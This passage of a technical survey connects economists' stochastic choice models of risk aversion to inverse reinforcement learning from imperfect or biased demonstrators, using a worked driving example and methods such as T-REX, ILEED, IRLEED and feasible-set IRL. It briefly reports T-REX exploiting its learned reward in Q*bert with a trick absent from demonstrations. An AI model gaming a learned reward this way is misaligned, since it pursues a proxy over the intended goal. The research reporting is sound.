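Economists noticed the problem well before they had this theorem and have proposed several remedies. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, traces it to utility having no natural unit. Multiplying a person's whole utility curve by ten changes none of their preferences, but in a model with errors of fixed size it makes the person look ten times as precise.

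Wilcox tested whether giving each person their own precision would help, using data in which 53 people each made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes from £0 to £150. More risk-averse people had higher estimated precision, and the logarithm of precision rose almost linearly with the CRRA coefficient, with a slope of 4.24. A slope above 4.09 was enough to keep the ranking consistent for the experiment's pairs of gambles with equal averages. But a new set of gambles with prizes of £100, £150 and £200 would need a slope above 4.61, which is outside the 90% confidence interval of 4.11 to 4.38, so the fix would have failed for them.

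His own remedy, contextual utility, divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer:

chance of playing safe = H( λ × (U(safe) − U(risky)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) )

where λ is the person's precision and H is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the one in the Boltzmann model. For the $8 choice the fraction is 0.105 for Anne and 0.039 for Bob. Tripling the stakes multiplies the top and bottom equally, so it changes nothing. Wilcox borrowed the idea from experiments on perception, in which people confuse the same tones more often when they hear them among a wider range of tones.

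Apesteguia and Ballester (*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, 2015) object that contextual utility can still fail when there are more than three possible outcomes. They also show that the original problem affects every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, not only the special pairs Wilcox studied. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Anyone with a CRRA coefficient above 0.19 prefers the $5. In the logit (Boltzmann) model, however, the chance of gambling falls only until the coefficient reaches 0.75, then starts to rise.

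Two quite different risk attitudes can therefore fit the same behaviour equally well. The learner also can't detect risk aversion above a certain level. In *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (2014), Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with CARA curves in which a person who never gambles would get an estimate of 0.32, because the model's predicted chance of gambling is lowest at that value.

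Their remedy puts the error in the risk attitude instead of the comparison. In a random-preference model, which they also call a random-parameter model, the person's coefficient varies a little from one choice to the next, and the person always picks the best option given the current coefficient. In the $60 example, the person gambles whenever the coefficient falls below 0.19. Someone whose coefficient is higher on average gambles less often, so the order never reverses.

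The choice of model affects the estimates. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted the standard model and a random-preference model to the choices of 253 people. The average CRRA coefficient was 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with random preferences. For the most risk-averse participants, the coefficients were 1.46 and 1.87. *Random Discounted Expected Utility*, which they later wrote with Gutiérrez-Daza, extends the random-preference approach to people who differ in both risk attitude and patience.

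However, random preferences are less suitable for careless demonstrators. If every coefficient a person might have favours the same option, the model predicts that the person will always choose it. Researchers usually add a small chance of a completely random choice, but then they must again decide how much behaviour to count as error. The model also treats a slip as if the person were really willing to take the risk at that moment, a mistake that a learner studying a tired driver needs to avoid.

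Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think some of this criticism is too strict. Suppose one gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, and another replaces the 100 with an even chance of 80 or 120. A moderately cautious person prefers the first. An extremely cautious person considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is 0 in both, and so hardly cares which they get. It seems reasonable for that person to choose almost at random, even though this means choosing the safer gamble less often than the moderately cautious person does.

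Keffert and Schweizer propose requiring a consistent order only where the strength of preference, measured in money, rises steadily with risk aversion. With CARA curves, a model meets this standard if it converts each gamble into the sure amount that the person values equally and adds the errors to those amounts. With CRRA curves, such a model doesn't always meet the standard, but it does when one of the options is certain. Using data from the same earlier experiment as Apesteguia and Ballester, Keffert and Schweizer also found that estimating a separate error level for each person brought most of the standard model's estimates into line with those from other models. Assuming one error level for everybody squeezed the estimates into a narrow range.

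Sung and Wincelberg reply that converting to sure amounts does not remove every reversal under their stricter standard. But Anne and Bob's choice is between a sure amount and a gamble, so the reversal in that example is a failure by either standard, and converting to sure amounts does remove it. The disagreement is about choices between two gambles, which are the usual kind on the road because hanging back is rarely free of risk.

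### What follows for inverse reinforcement learning

None of these economists discusses IRL, but the problem should also affect any learner that uses a CRRA or CARA curve in a Boltzmann model. Sung and Wincelberg prove a similar result for choices among many options, using a class of models that includes the Boltzmann model. A learner that estimated each driver's curve and β from quiet roads might predict that its most cautious driver will be the least cautious where there is more to lose. Fixing β for everybody, as Ratliff and Mazumdar did in their experiments, removes one unknown but makes the problem worse, because the learner must then treat any difference in precision between demonstrators as a difference in attitude.

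The theorem covers only people who avoid risk, but simple utility curves for people who seek it have a similar defect. If one person's utility is x² and another's is x³, the second is keener on gambling. Halving the stakes divides the first person's utility gap by four and the second's by eight. So at low enough stakes, a model that gives both people equal errors predicts that the keener gambler will gamble less often.

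IRL tasks often have a known maximum reward, as in Lazzati and Metelli's model, and that maximum keeps the ratio of second derivatives bounded for many curves. Dividing utility gaps by the range of outcomes, as Wilcox does, would also be easy to program, but it might give odd results for driving. If each choice includes a remote chance of a crash with a penalty of 60, the range is so wide that saving a minute adds almost nothing to the scaled utility gap, and the model would predict nearly random driving unless λ were very large.

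### Risk aversion that comes from imprecision

In the work described so far, people know what each option is worth to them but choose carelessly. Other researchers place the error earlier, in how people perceive the amounts and probabilities. On this view, part of what researchers measure as risk attitude is a side effect of noisy perception.

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) starts from two facts that are hard to explain with a utility curve: people are surprisingly cautious about tiny sums, and they don't always make the same choice twice. In the model, the person wants the highest average payment but perceives each amount only imprecisely. Because an extreme impression is more likely to be wrong, the person's best estimate of each amount is closer to a typical amount than the impression is. Large amounts therefore seem smaller, relative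 to small ones, than they are.

Suppose the choice is between a sure amount C and a chance p of a larger amount X. The person is indifferent when

X = C × (1/p)^(1/s)

where s is 1 if perception is perfect and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. With perfect perception, an even chance of $20 is just as good as a sure $10. At s = 0.8 the prize has to be $23.80, and at s = 0.67 it has to be about $28. An observer who fitted a utility curve would call this person risk-averse, although the person is doing the best they can to maximise the average. For losses the same effect looks like risk seeking, since a big loss seems less bad compared with a small one.

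*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* reports a follow-up experiment in which the three researchers asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. The size of the prize affected whether people bid above or below the lottery's average value, and by what proportion. A CRRA curve can't produce this pattern, because it keeps that proportion the same for any size of prize. The researchers could explain the pattern by attributing every departure from risk-neutral bidding to cognitive noise.

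In *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, Barretto-García, de Hollander and colleagues (2023) used a perceptual task and brain scans to measure how precisely participants perceived magnitudes. They compared this precision with the same people's choices in a separate task about money and risk. Participants with more precise representations in the parietal cortex chose more consistently and were less risk-averse. This is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that sharpening someone's perception would make them less risk-averse.

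It also seems to conflict with a 2017 experiment by Bruner, which Sung and Wincelberg cite as evidence that more risk-averse people make fewer errors. The two studies may have measured different kinds of noise. Bruner measured errors by how often people chose the more spread-out of two options with the same average. Someone who barely dislikes risk is nearly indifferent between such options and will often choose the more spread-out one, even if they perceive the amounts clearly.

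People may also misperceive probabilities, often treating a 10% chance as larger than it is and a 90% chance as smaller. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, similarly explain this as the best estimate from a noisy internal signal. They infer that people distinguish probabilities most finely near 0 and 1. Their model predicted judgments of dot patterns, lottery prices and risky choices better than fixed weighting curves did. When the researchers changed how often different proportions of dots appeared, participants' expectations shifted to match, but their precision was still highest near 0 and 1. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a driver's distorted sense of risk may depend on which roads they are used to, and someone could mistake it for a fixed trait.

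### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, went further by removing the risk. In five similar experiments, participants said how much they valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25. They also valued "mirrors" of the lotteries, which had the same complicated description but a guaranteed payment. The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, so it is worth exactly $2.50.

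People valued the lotteries and their riskless mirrors almost identically. Even with mirrors, which involved no probabilities or possible losses, they appeared to overweight small probabilities and dislike losses. Those who showed these patterns strongly with mirrors also tended to show them strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a reaction to complexity.

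Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalyse the data and attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. They report that the match came from the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern in mirror valuations disappears only if one both excludes everyone who made even one error and uses the median. The average valuation in that same small group still shows the pattern. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he adds that he never meant to reject prospect theory, which describes how people choose but leaves open why.

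The median and the average can differ like this if most of the careful participants did the sum correctly and a minority were far off. In that case complexity would explain the apparent risk attitudes of only some people. But the criticism still raises a problem for learning attitudes from behaviour, because if Banki and colleagues are right, confusion alone made three-quarters of a sample appear to have well-known attitudes to risk.

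Other departures from utility are too regular to count as noise. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested whether people's lottery choices follow a few simple rules, such as comparing only the most likely payoffs or avoiding the choice they might regret most. In the largest dataset, 61.5% of the 686 people followed such rules more closely than prospect theory with random errors would predict. That share fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance in which gambles people saw. The average excess was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.006 in a second dataset. Still, a driver who compares only the most likely payoffs would follow the car ahead closely on every trip, like the driver in the first section who treats a 2% risk as zero. A Boltzmann learner would model this as either a taste for risk or noise.

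### A stable attitude under changing noise

A person whose risk attitude never changes can seem to have two attitudes if their precision, β, changes. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safe option, with a utility gap of 0.5. They choose it 88% of the time at β = 4 but only 62% of the time at β = 1.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) used this point to re-examine the classic finding that people seem more cautious when they choose between two lotteries than when they put a price on each. Many researchers have concluded from this finding that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the two methods is faulty. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead worked out which results are possible if preferences are stable but the two methods involve different amounts of noise.

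The researchers collected 323 earlier experiments and another 424 in which the same people had done both tasks. In 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing. Yet even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second were significantly inconsistent with stable preferences.

The evidence for stable preferences is still mixed. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assumed normal distributions throughout, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. A rejection could also mean that the assumptions about noise were wrong. The weaker tests seem to have missed real differences, but those differences don't match the standard account.

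### What tiredness changes

The same ambiguity arises when a demonstrator gets tired, with an added difficulty. Nobody tells the learner when the noise level changed.

Suppose tiredness lowers β from 10 to 1 for the driver who feels a crash as −60. On a road where the crash risk is 2%, a learner that holds β at 10 would fit the extra close following by changing the crash value from −60 to about −49. The tired driver behaves the same on this road as one who has become more tolerant of crashes, but the two behave differently on other roads.

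| Driver | Crash risk 1% | Crash risk 2% | Crash risk 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (cost 60, β = 10) | 98% | 8% | 0% |
| Tired (cost 60, β = 1) | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| More tolerant (cost 49, β = 10) | 99% | 44% | 0% |

The figures show how often each driver follows closely. Tiredness makes the driver take more bad risks and fewer good ones, while a change of attitude can only make the driver more willing to take both kinds or less willing to take both. Five trips at a 1% crash risk would usually be enough to tell the tired driver from the more tolerant one, because the tolerant driver has about a 96% chance of following closely on all five and the tired driver about a 7% chance.

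An experiment on fatigue needs some gambles that are worth taking and some that aren't. If most of the gambles are bad, tired people will look reckless, and if most are good, they will look cautious. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies of sleep loss.

Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2017), in *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, measured consistency and risk taking separately. They randomly assigned people to sessions at a time of day that did or did not suit their body clock, and asked them to divide money between two risky assets. The sleepier group chose about as consistently as the other group but took more risk, which is evidence of a changed attitude to risk rather than more random error. However, someone who falls back on a crude rule when sleepy can also be perfectly consistent, so the result doesn't show that the sleepier participants weighed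 the risks and accepted them.

Studies of sleep loss and risk taking have produced conflicting results. Venkatraman, Huettel and colleagues (2011), in *Sleep deprivation biases the neural mechanisms underlying economic preferences*, found that after one night without sleep people moved from protecting themselves against losses to pursuing larger gains. Maric, Montvai and colleagues (2017), in *Insufficient sleep*, found no increase in risk seeking after one night without sleep, but they did find an increase after a week of five-hour nights. The participants did not notice this change in themselves. The study had only 14 participants, all young men, so it is weak evidence that one night without sleep has no effect.

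The increases in risk-taking are hard to explain if tiredness only blurs perception. In Khaw and colleagues' model, more noise should make people more cautious about gains, because a large prize looks smaller. Sleep loss might instead change what people want, blur probabilities more than amounts, or make people less willing to do the arithmetic. A tired driver may also have a good reason to hurry, since getting home is worth more to someone who needs to sleep.

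### Letting the parameters drift

A learner can allow for such changes by letting its parameters vary over time. It usually assumes that a parameter changes only a little from one moment to the next, and finds the sequence of values that best explains the recorded choices. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) does this for the reward, and applies the method to mice exploring a maze. Letting the reward vary suits an animal that gets less thirsty as it drinks, but it could make a demonstrator who is only getting tired appear to be changing goals.

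Letting β drift instead has the opposite weakness, because the learner can attribute a real change of attitude to β. In the Boltzmann model, only the product of β and the difference in value affects the choice. Halving a tired driver's β therefore has the same effect as halving the value of everything the driver cares about, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Fatigue can look like a change in risk attitude when the learner lets only one reward drift, such as the crash penalty, and keeps β fixed.

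The learner can in principle let both parameters drift if the driver keeps meeting both kinds of road in the table. But the faster it allows them to change, the fewer of the driver's choices it can use to estimate them at any one time. If someone drives for an hour on a road with a steady 2% crash risk and follows closely more and more often, they could be tiring or growing bolder, and the learner can't tell which under any drift model.

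## Combining demonstrators of unequal quality

Recordings of one driver may not show whether that driver is growing tired or bold. Recordings of other people can help, because someone else may handle the same road better. Many datasets already mix people. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robotics collection with 54 contributors. Treating all the contributors as one expert wastes the skill of the best ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proves that a standard IRL learner given equal amounts of data from each person performs only as well as their average.

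To do better, the learner needs information about which demonstrators to trust, and when. This can come from rankings, patterns in the data, or a stated limit on how badly each demonstrator performs.

### Three drivers

Suppose a car must learn to drive on an ordinary trip, with the values from the first section: 1 for hanging back, 2 for following closely without a crash, and −60 for a crash. It has recordings of three people on roads where following closely carries a crash risk of 1%, 2% or 4%. All three people face the same risks, and skill here means choosing consistently (a high β). The last three columns show how often each person follows closely.

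| Driver | Crash feels like | Uneventful close trip feels like | β | 1% risk | 2% risk | 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and bold | −40 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Clumsy and cautious | −80 | 2 | 1 | 54% | 35% | 9% |
| Skilled but hurried | −60 | 2.5 | 10 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Best choice on an ordinary trip | −60 | 2 | – | follow closely | hang back | hang back |

On the 2% road, every close-following trip has a loss of 0.24. The average loss per trip is therefore 0.20 for the bold driver, 0.22 for the hurried one and 0.08 for the clumsy one. But over an equal mix of the three roads, the clumsy driver does worst, with an average loss of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for each of the others.

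The methods in this section all assume that demonstrators share one true reward and differ in how well they pursue it. They therefore assume that a bold driver is mistaken, even when that driver really does mind a crash less than others do.

### Learning from rankings

T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, starts from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and R is the total for a whole recording. To predict which of two recordings ranks higher, T-REX applies the Boltzmann model to their totals, with β = 1. The loss for a ranked pair is then

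ln(1 + e^(R(worse) − R(better)))

and the program adds this up over all the pairs. Training lowers the loss by giving better recordings higher totals, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises the learned reward.

T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas most IRL methods look for one that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. This allows the learner to extrapolate beyond the best demonstration. With 12 recordings per game from partly trained programs, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the ranked pairs. Crowd workers' rankings agreed with the true scores for 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, and with these rankings T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the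 eight games. Researchers have since applied it to surgical electrocautery.

A high score doesn't prove that T-REX found the right reward. In Q*bert, the best demonstration scored 800, and T-REX scored about 32,000 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations included this trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. T-REX scored zero in another game, Hero.

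D-REX removes the need for a human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a policy to copy the demonstrations. They then make it act at random some of the time, in growing proportions, and rank the noisier recordings lower. T-REX does the rest. This requires the copied policy to be better than random, and more noise to make it worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The researchers also prove that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrators' average if

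best achievable value − demonstrators' average value > policy error + 2 × (reward error) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and policy error measures how differently the learned and best policies behave. So a poor demonstrator is easier to beat, as long as the learned reward is accurate. Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, point out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, and they weight each comparison by how far apart the levels are.

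For the three drivers, the usefulness of a ranking depends on what it measures. If passengers rank trips by how they turned out, they put uneventful close-following trips first, trips spent hanging back second and crashes last. This order is correct, but it fits a crash value of −10 as well as one of −60. Under the Boltzmann model, a passenger would rank a crash worth −10 above a trip worth 1 about once in 60,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of rankings would distinguish the two values. Yet following closely on the 2% road is worth 1.76 if a crash is worth −10, and 0.76 if it is worth −60.

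Ranking the drivers themselves puts the clumsy driver last overall, so T-REX may learn to treat hanging back on the 2% road as bad driving. Passengers could instead rank each decision by whether the risk was worth taking, but they would then supply the risk attitude that the learner is supposed to find.

D-REX also gets the 2% road wrong. A policy that copies the three drivers follows closely there on 70% of trips, and noise improves this by moving it towards 50%. On the other two roads noise does so much harm that the average loss still rises, from 0.09 to 0.35, so D-REX's assumption that more noise makes performance worse holds for the task as a whole. But close following on the 2% road is more common in the less noisy recordings, so the learned reward will probably favour close following there.

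### Estimating each driver's expertise

If nobody can rank the drivers, the learner can try to estimate their expertise from the recordings. The method of Beliaev and colleagues, called ILEED, treats every demonstrator as an expert who sometimes acts at random:

chance of an action = ρ × (the expert's chance) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

The expertise level ρ runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between situations, so one person can be expert on motorways and another in town. The program looks for the expert policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable. In tests on grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames, it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% and a maximum of 60%.

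ILEED gives the wrong result for the clumsy driver, whose errors aren't random. In the model, random choice can pull a driver's frequency of close following towards 50% but never past it. If the expert usually follows closely on the 2% road, the model's closest fit to the clumsy driver's 35% is 50%, at ρ = 0. If the expert usually hangs back, the model's closest fit to both skilled drivers is 50%, which is a much worse fit. ILEED would therefore infer that experts follow closely on this road and that the clumsy driver has no expertise there. It would treat the clumsy driver's caution as a lack of skill, even though this is the one road where that driver does best.

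The expert's own behaviour is also uncertain. The hurried driver's 92% could come from perfectly copying an expert who follows closely on 92% of trips, or equally from a driver with ρ = 0.85 copying an expert who always does. Beliaev and colleagues show when the data are enough to distinguish such explanations. Their model describes each situation by the skills it requires and each person by how good they are at those skills. If situations share enough skills, lowering everyone's expertise on one road also lowers it on others, where it would no longer fit the recordings. With unlimited data, the program then recovers the true expert policy, provided that it is given the skills each situation requires and that people err only in the way the model allows.

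IRLEED, the successor by Beliaev and Pedarsani, allows for systematic errors as well. Driver i acts on the reward

r_i = r + b_i

where r is the reward that everyone shares and b_i is that driver's bias. The driver then chooses by the Boltzmann model with a personal precision β_i. The program adjusts each bias to match one driver's behaviour, and adjusts the shared reward to match everybody's, with more weight on precise drivers. That weighting is sensible when precision goes with good judgement. Among these three drivers, the precise ones are the reckless ones.

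Given all three roads, IRLEED could infer that the clumsy driver is both imprecise and cautious, a combination ILEED can't represent. The 2% road alone would not be enough, just as it couldn't distinguish a tired driver from a more tolerant one. As in the first section, recordings from different roads don't distinguish the hurried driver from a bold one, so IRLEED would treat the hurried driver as someone who values a crash at about −40.

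Even if the learner knows every driver's own reward, it still has to find the shared one. Raising the shared crash cost by 20 and lowering every driver's bias by 20 leaves the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several that fit equally well, so they can't guarantee that the program finds it. They penalise large biases because otherwise the shared reward could be zero, with the biases accounting for all the drivers' behaviour. With plenty of data and a light penalty on squared biases, the shared crash cost would end up near the average of the three drivers' apparent costs, (40 + 80 + 40) / 3, or about 53. That is high enough to favour hanging back on the 2% road, but only because one driver's excessive caution offsets the others' recklessness.

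In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid-world experiments, IRLEED scored 30.3% higher than standard IRL on average. The gains were especially large when demonstrators were precise but strongly biased, like a skilled but reckless driver. On two Atari games with a mixture of simulated and human recordings, IRLEED scored 17% higher than a standard method and 41% higher than ILEED. But the grid-world tests drew each demonstrator's bias at random from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel. This would not happen with drivers who are all in a hurry, because their biases point the same way.

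### Declaring how badly each driver may do

An analyst can state each demonstrator's expertise in advance instead of estimating it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) imagine a racing team that records professionals and trainees. The professionals are optimal, and the team knows an upper limit on how much worse each trainee does. In a simple task where a professional takes one action and a trainee another, the limit caps the difference between the rewards for the two actions. A trainee adds no information about the rewards if they behave exactly like the professional or if their limit is very loose.

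Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the professional. The analyst declares a bound ε for each demonstrator, and the learner keeps every reward under which

best achievable value − demonstrator's value ≤ ε

for all of them. Each demonstrator has a feasible set, and the learner takes the intersection. The rewards must add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all towards zero would satisfy any bound. No model of human error comes into it. All the assumptions are in the bounds, which must be high enough not to exclude the true reward.

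The following table applies this to the 2% road, where the only unknown is the crash cost, whose true value is 60. An exact bound equals the driver's true average loss.

| Driver | Exact bound | Crash costs it allows | Crash costs allowed if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and bold | 0.20 | up to 60 | 18 to 54 |
| Clumsy and cautious | 0.08 | 42 to 60 | 40 to 62 |
| Skilled but hurried | 0.22 | up to 60 | up to 53 |
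| All three together | – | 42 to 60 | 40 to 53 |

With exact bounds, the hurried driver adds nothing to the bold one, since both rule out only crash costs above 60. The clumsy driver rules out costs below 42, because hanging back so often would be too large a mistake if the cost were that low. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, a new demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards exactly when some reward still in the set would make that demonstrator's loss exceed their bound. A sufficient condition is easier to check. Suppose a share α of the newcomer's behaviour consists of situation-action pairs that nobody else recorded, and the other demonstrators cover n pairs. The set must shrink if the newcomer's bound is below α / n. With α at 30% and n at 60, the bound would have to be below 0.005, so only a very good newcomer would meet this condition.

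Kim and colleagues also prove two guarantees about how close the set comes to the rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is optimal. One of them needs demonstrators who are nearly optimal between them. Under any reward in the set, the optimal policy loses at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d records how often a weighted mixture of the demonstrators takes each action in each situation, d* does the same for the optimal policy, the bars add up the differences, and ε is the mixture's average bound. The learner can use whichever mixture makes this smallest. A precise driver with ordinary tastes, who follows closely on 8% of trips on the 2% road and has an exact bound of 0.02, would narrow the range of crash costs to between 47 and 60.

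The other guarantee doesn't require good demonstrators, but it does require accurate bounds. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose loss relative to the optimal policy, under some correct reward, is nearly as large as the bound permits. If that loss is enough larger under the wrong reward to exceed the bound, the wrong reward is ruled out. For example, suppose the analyst can declare a separate bound for each road. The clumsy driver loses 0.17 per trip on the 1% road by hanging back too often, and an exact bound there rules out crash costs below 60. The hurried driver's bound on the 2% road rules out costs above 60. Because the two drivers have opposite faults, their bounds together identify the cost as exactly 60, even though both drive poorly.

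Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move a walker to another square. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, while in the other, each knew just one portal, different from the others'. They compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one reward to all the recordings using a version of the Boltzmann model. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, so lower is better.

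| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The feasible-set method preferred the correct answer to one with a wrong tool name in 70% of cases on average, and in 75% with all five demonstrators. Maximum entropy did so in 32%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favors the feasible-set method because it also received a deliberately bad answer with "unknown"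 in place of every tool, which showed it the same mistake the demonstrators made.

The grid-world and language-model demonstrators lacked different pieces of knowledge, so at least one of them always knew the right answer. The analyst also needs a source for the bounds. Calculating that the hurried driver loses 0.22 per trip requires knowing how bad a crash is, which is what the learner is meant to infer. Scores based on written safety rules might provide a rough substitute.

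An analyst who thinks the hurried driver is skilled may well set that driver's bound too low. The last column of the table of drivers shows the result when every bound is 0.1. The true crash cost of 60 is excluded, but the three ranges still overlap, so nothing indicates a mistake. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and lowering them gradually while monitoring performance and how badly the data violate the constraints. On the 2% road, this would give no warning, because a crash cost of 48 makes the two actions equally good and so satisfies every driver's bound even at ε = 0. As the bounds tightened, the learner's estimate would move from 60 towards 48, making the reckless choices look closer to optimal. Recordings from the 1% road could produce a contradiction, but the clumsy driver's slips would cause it, and the analyst might loosen the wrong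 driver's bound.

### When most drivers are reckless in the same way

Now suppose the group is nine hurried drivers and the clumsy one. Under the same assumptions as before, IRLEED's shared crash cost falls from about 53 to 44. The learner now rates close following as right on the 2% road, although the hurried majority has provided no new kind of evidence.

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail in this way no matter how good the best demonstrator is. In their example, one person nearly always takes the better of two actions and many others always take the worse one. If there are enough of these others, the learned reward favours the worse action by a fixed amount, even as the good demonstrator approaches perfection. The feasible set avoids this because the good demonstrator has a tight bound and the others' bounds are too loose to rule anything out. However, the proof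 fixes each person's β in advance and requires it to be above zero, so it doesn't cover a learner that could ignore the bad demonstrators by setting their β to zero.

The corresponding example for T-REX and D-REX is less convincing. It has one perfect demonstrator, two mediocre ones and one bad one, and the ranking compares the others only with the bad one. The learner gives the whole reward to the mediocre action because two comparisons support it and only one supports the best action. But a real ranking would normally compare the perfect demonstrator with the mediocre ones too, and adding even one such comparison is enough to give the best action the highest reward.

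With exact bounds, the feasible set for the nine hurried drivers and the clumsy one is still 42 to 60, because repeating a constraint doesn't strengthen it. But the majority can still influence which reward the learner picks from that set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a policy assumed to be much worse, such as random choice. On the 2% road, this group follows closely on 87% of trips and a random driver on 50%, so the result is the lowest crash cost available, 42, which makes close following the better choice. The problem would be worse if every driver followed closely on every trip there, because any crash cost below 48 would then make their driving on that road faultless, and no bound on that road, however accurate, could exclude such a crash cost.

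*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for groups in which good behaviour is rare. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two styles, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and the differences between demonstrators show which actions come from the same style. In one test, only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 5,932, compared with 1,377 for ILEED and 5,542 for a standard method trained only on the optimal actions. However, the researchers set the share of data treated as optimal to the true average share, which an analyst with real recordings wouldn't know.

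The two-style assumption suits people who drive carefully on some days and hurry on others. A program that uses it can't distinguish a bold driver from a hurried one, because both would use the close-following style more often. The recordings also don't show which style is the good one. Pan and colleagues found that the program sometimes swaps the two, so they ask an expert to check a few of its labels. One label worked about as well as five. For a group of reckless drivers, the expert has to be someone who doesn't share their habits.

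## Using stated safety rules to detect corner-cutting

A written safety rule can be used in place of the outside expert, because it stays the same however many drivers break it. It may also distinguish a driver who minds a crash less than most people do from one who is rushing because they are late for work. The two would be hard to tell apart from recordings alone, but only the late driver would agree that they had left too little room.

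Checking a drive against a safety rule shows only whether the driver broke the rule. To classify a breach as corner-cutting, a learner also needs evidence that the driver knew about the breach, could have avoided it and thinks the rule is right.

### Errors and violations

Safety researchers divide unsafe acts into errors and violations. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. Corner-cutting is a violation, but a driver who knows the rule on following distance, considers it too strict and drives closer also commits one.

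Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they did various unsafe things. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and mostly harmless lapses. *Impulsive and Self-Regulatory Processes in Risky Driving Among Young People* quotes a later version of the questionnaire, in which ignoring a motorway speed limit is a violation, nearly hitting a cyclist on a left turn is an error, and taking the wrong exit from a roundabout is a lapse. In the 1990 study, violations declined with age but errors did not, and men of all ages reported more violations than women. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found the same three groups among more than 1,600 drivers.

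Reason and colleagues concluded that errors come from the way people process information, while violations need a social or motivational explanation. Practice and feedback can reduce errors, but a driver who speeds on purpose already knows how to drive more slowly. For violations, the Irish Health and Safety Authority's guide *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* recommends explaining the reasons for a rule, supervising more closely, and removing reasons to cut corners, such as unrealistic targets and unnecessary rules.

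A learner can correct for errors by treating them as noise and lowering β, but this doesn't work for the late driver, because haste pushes every choice in the same direction.

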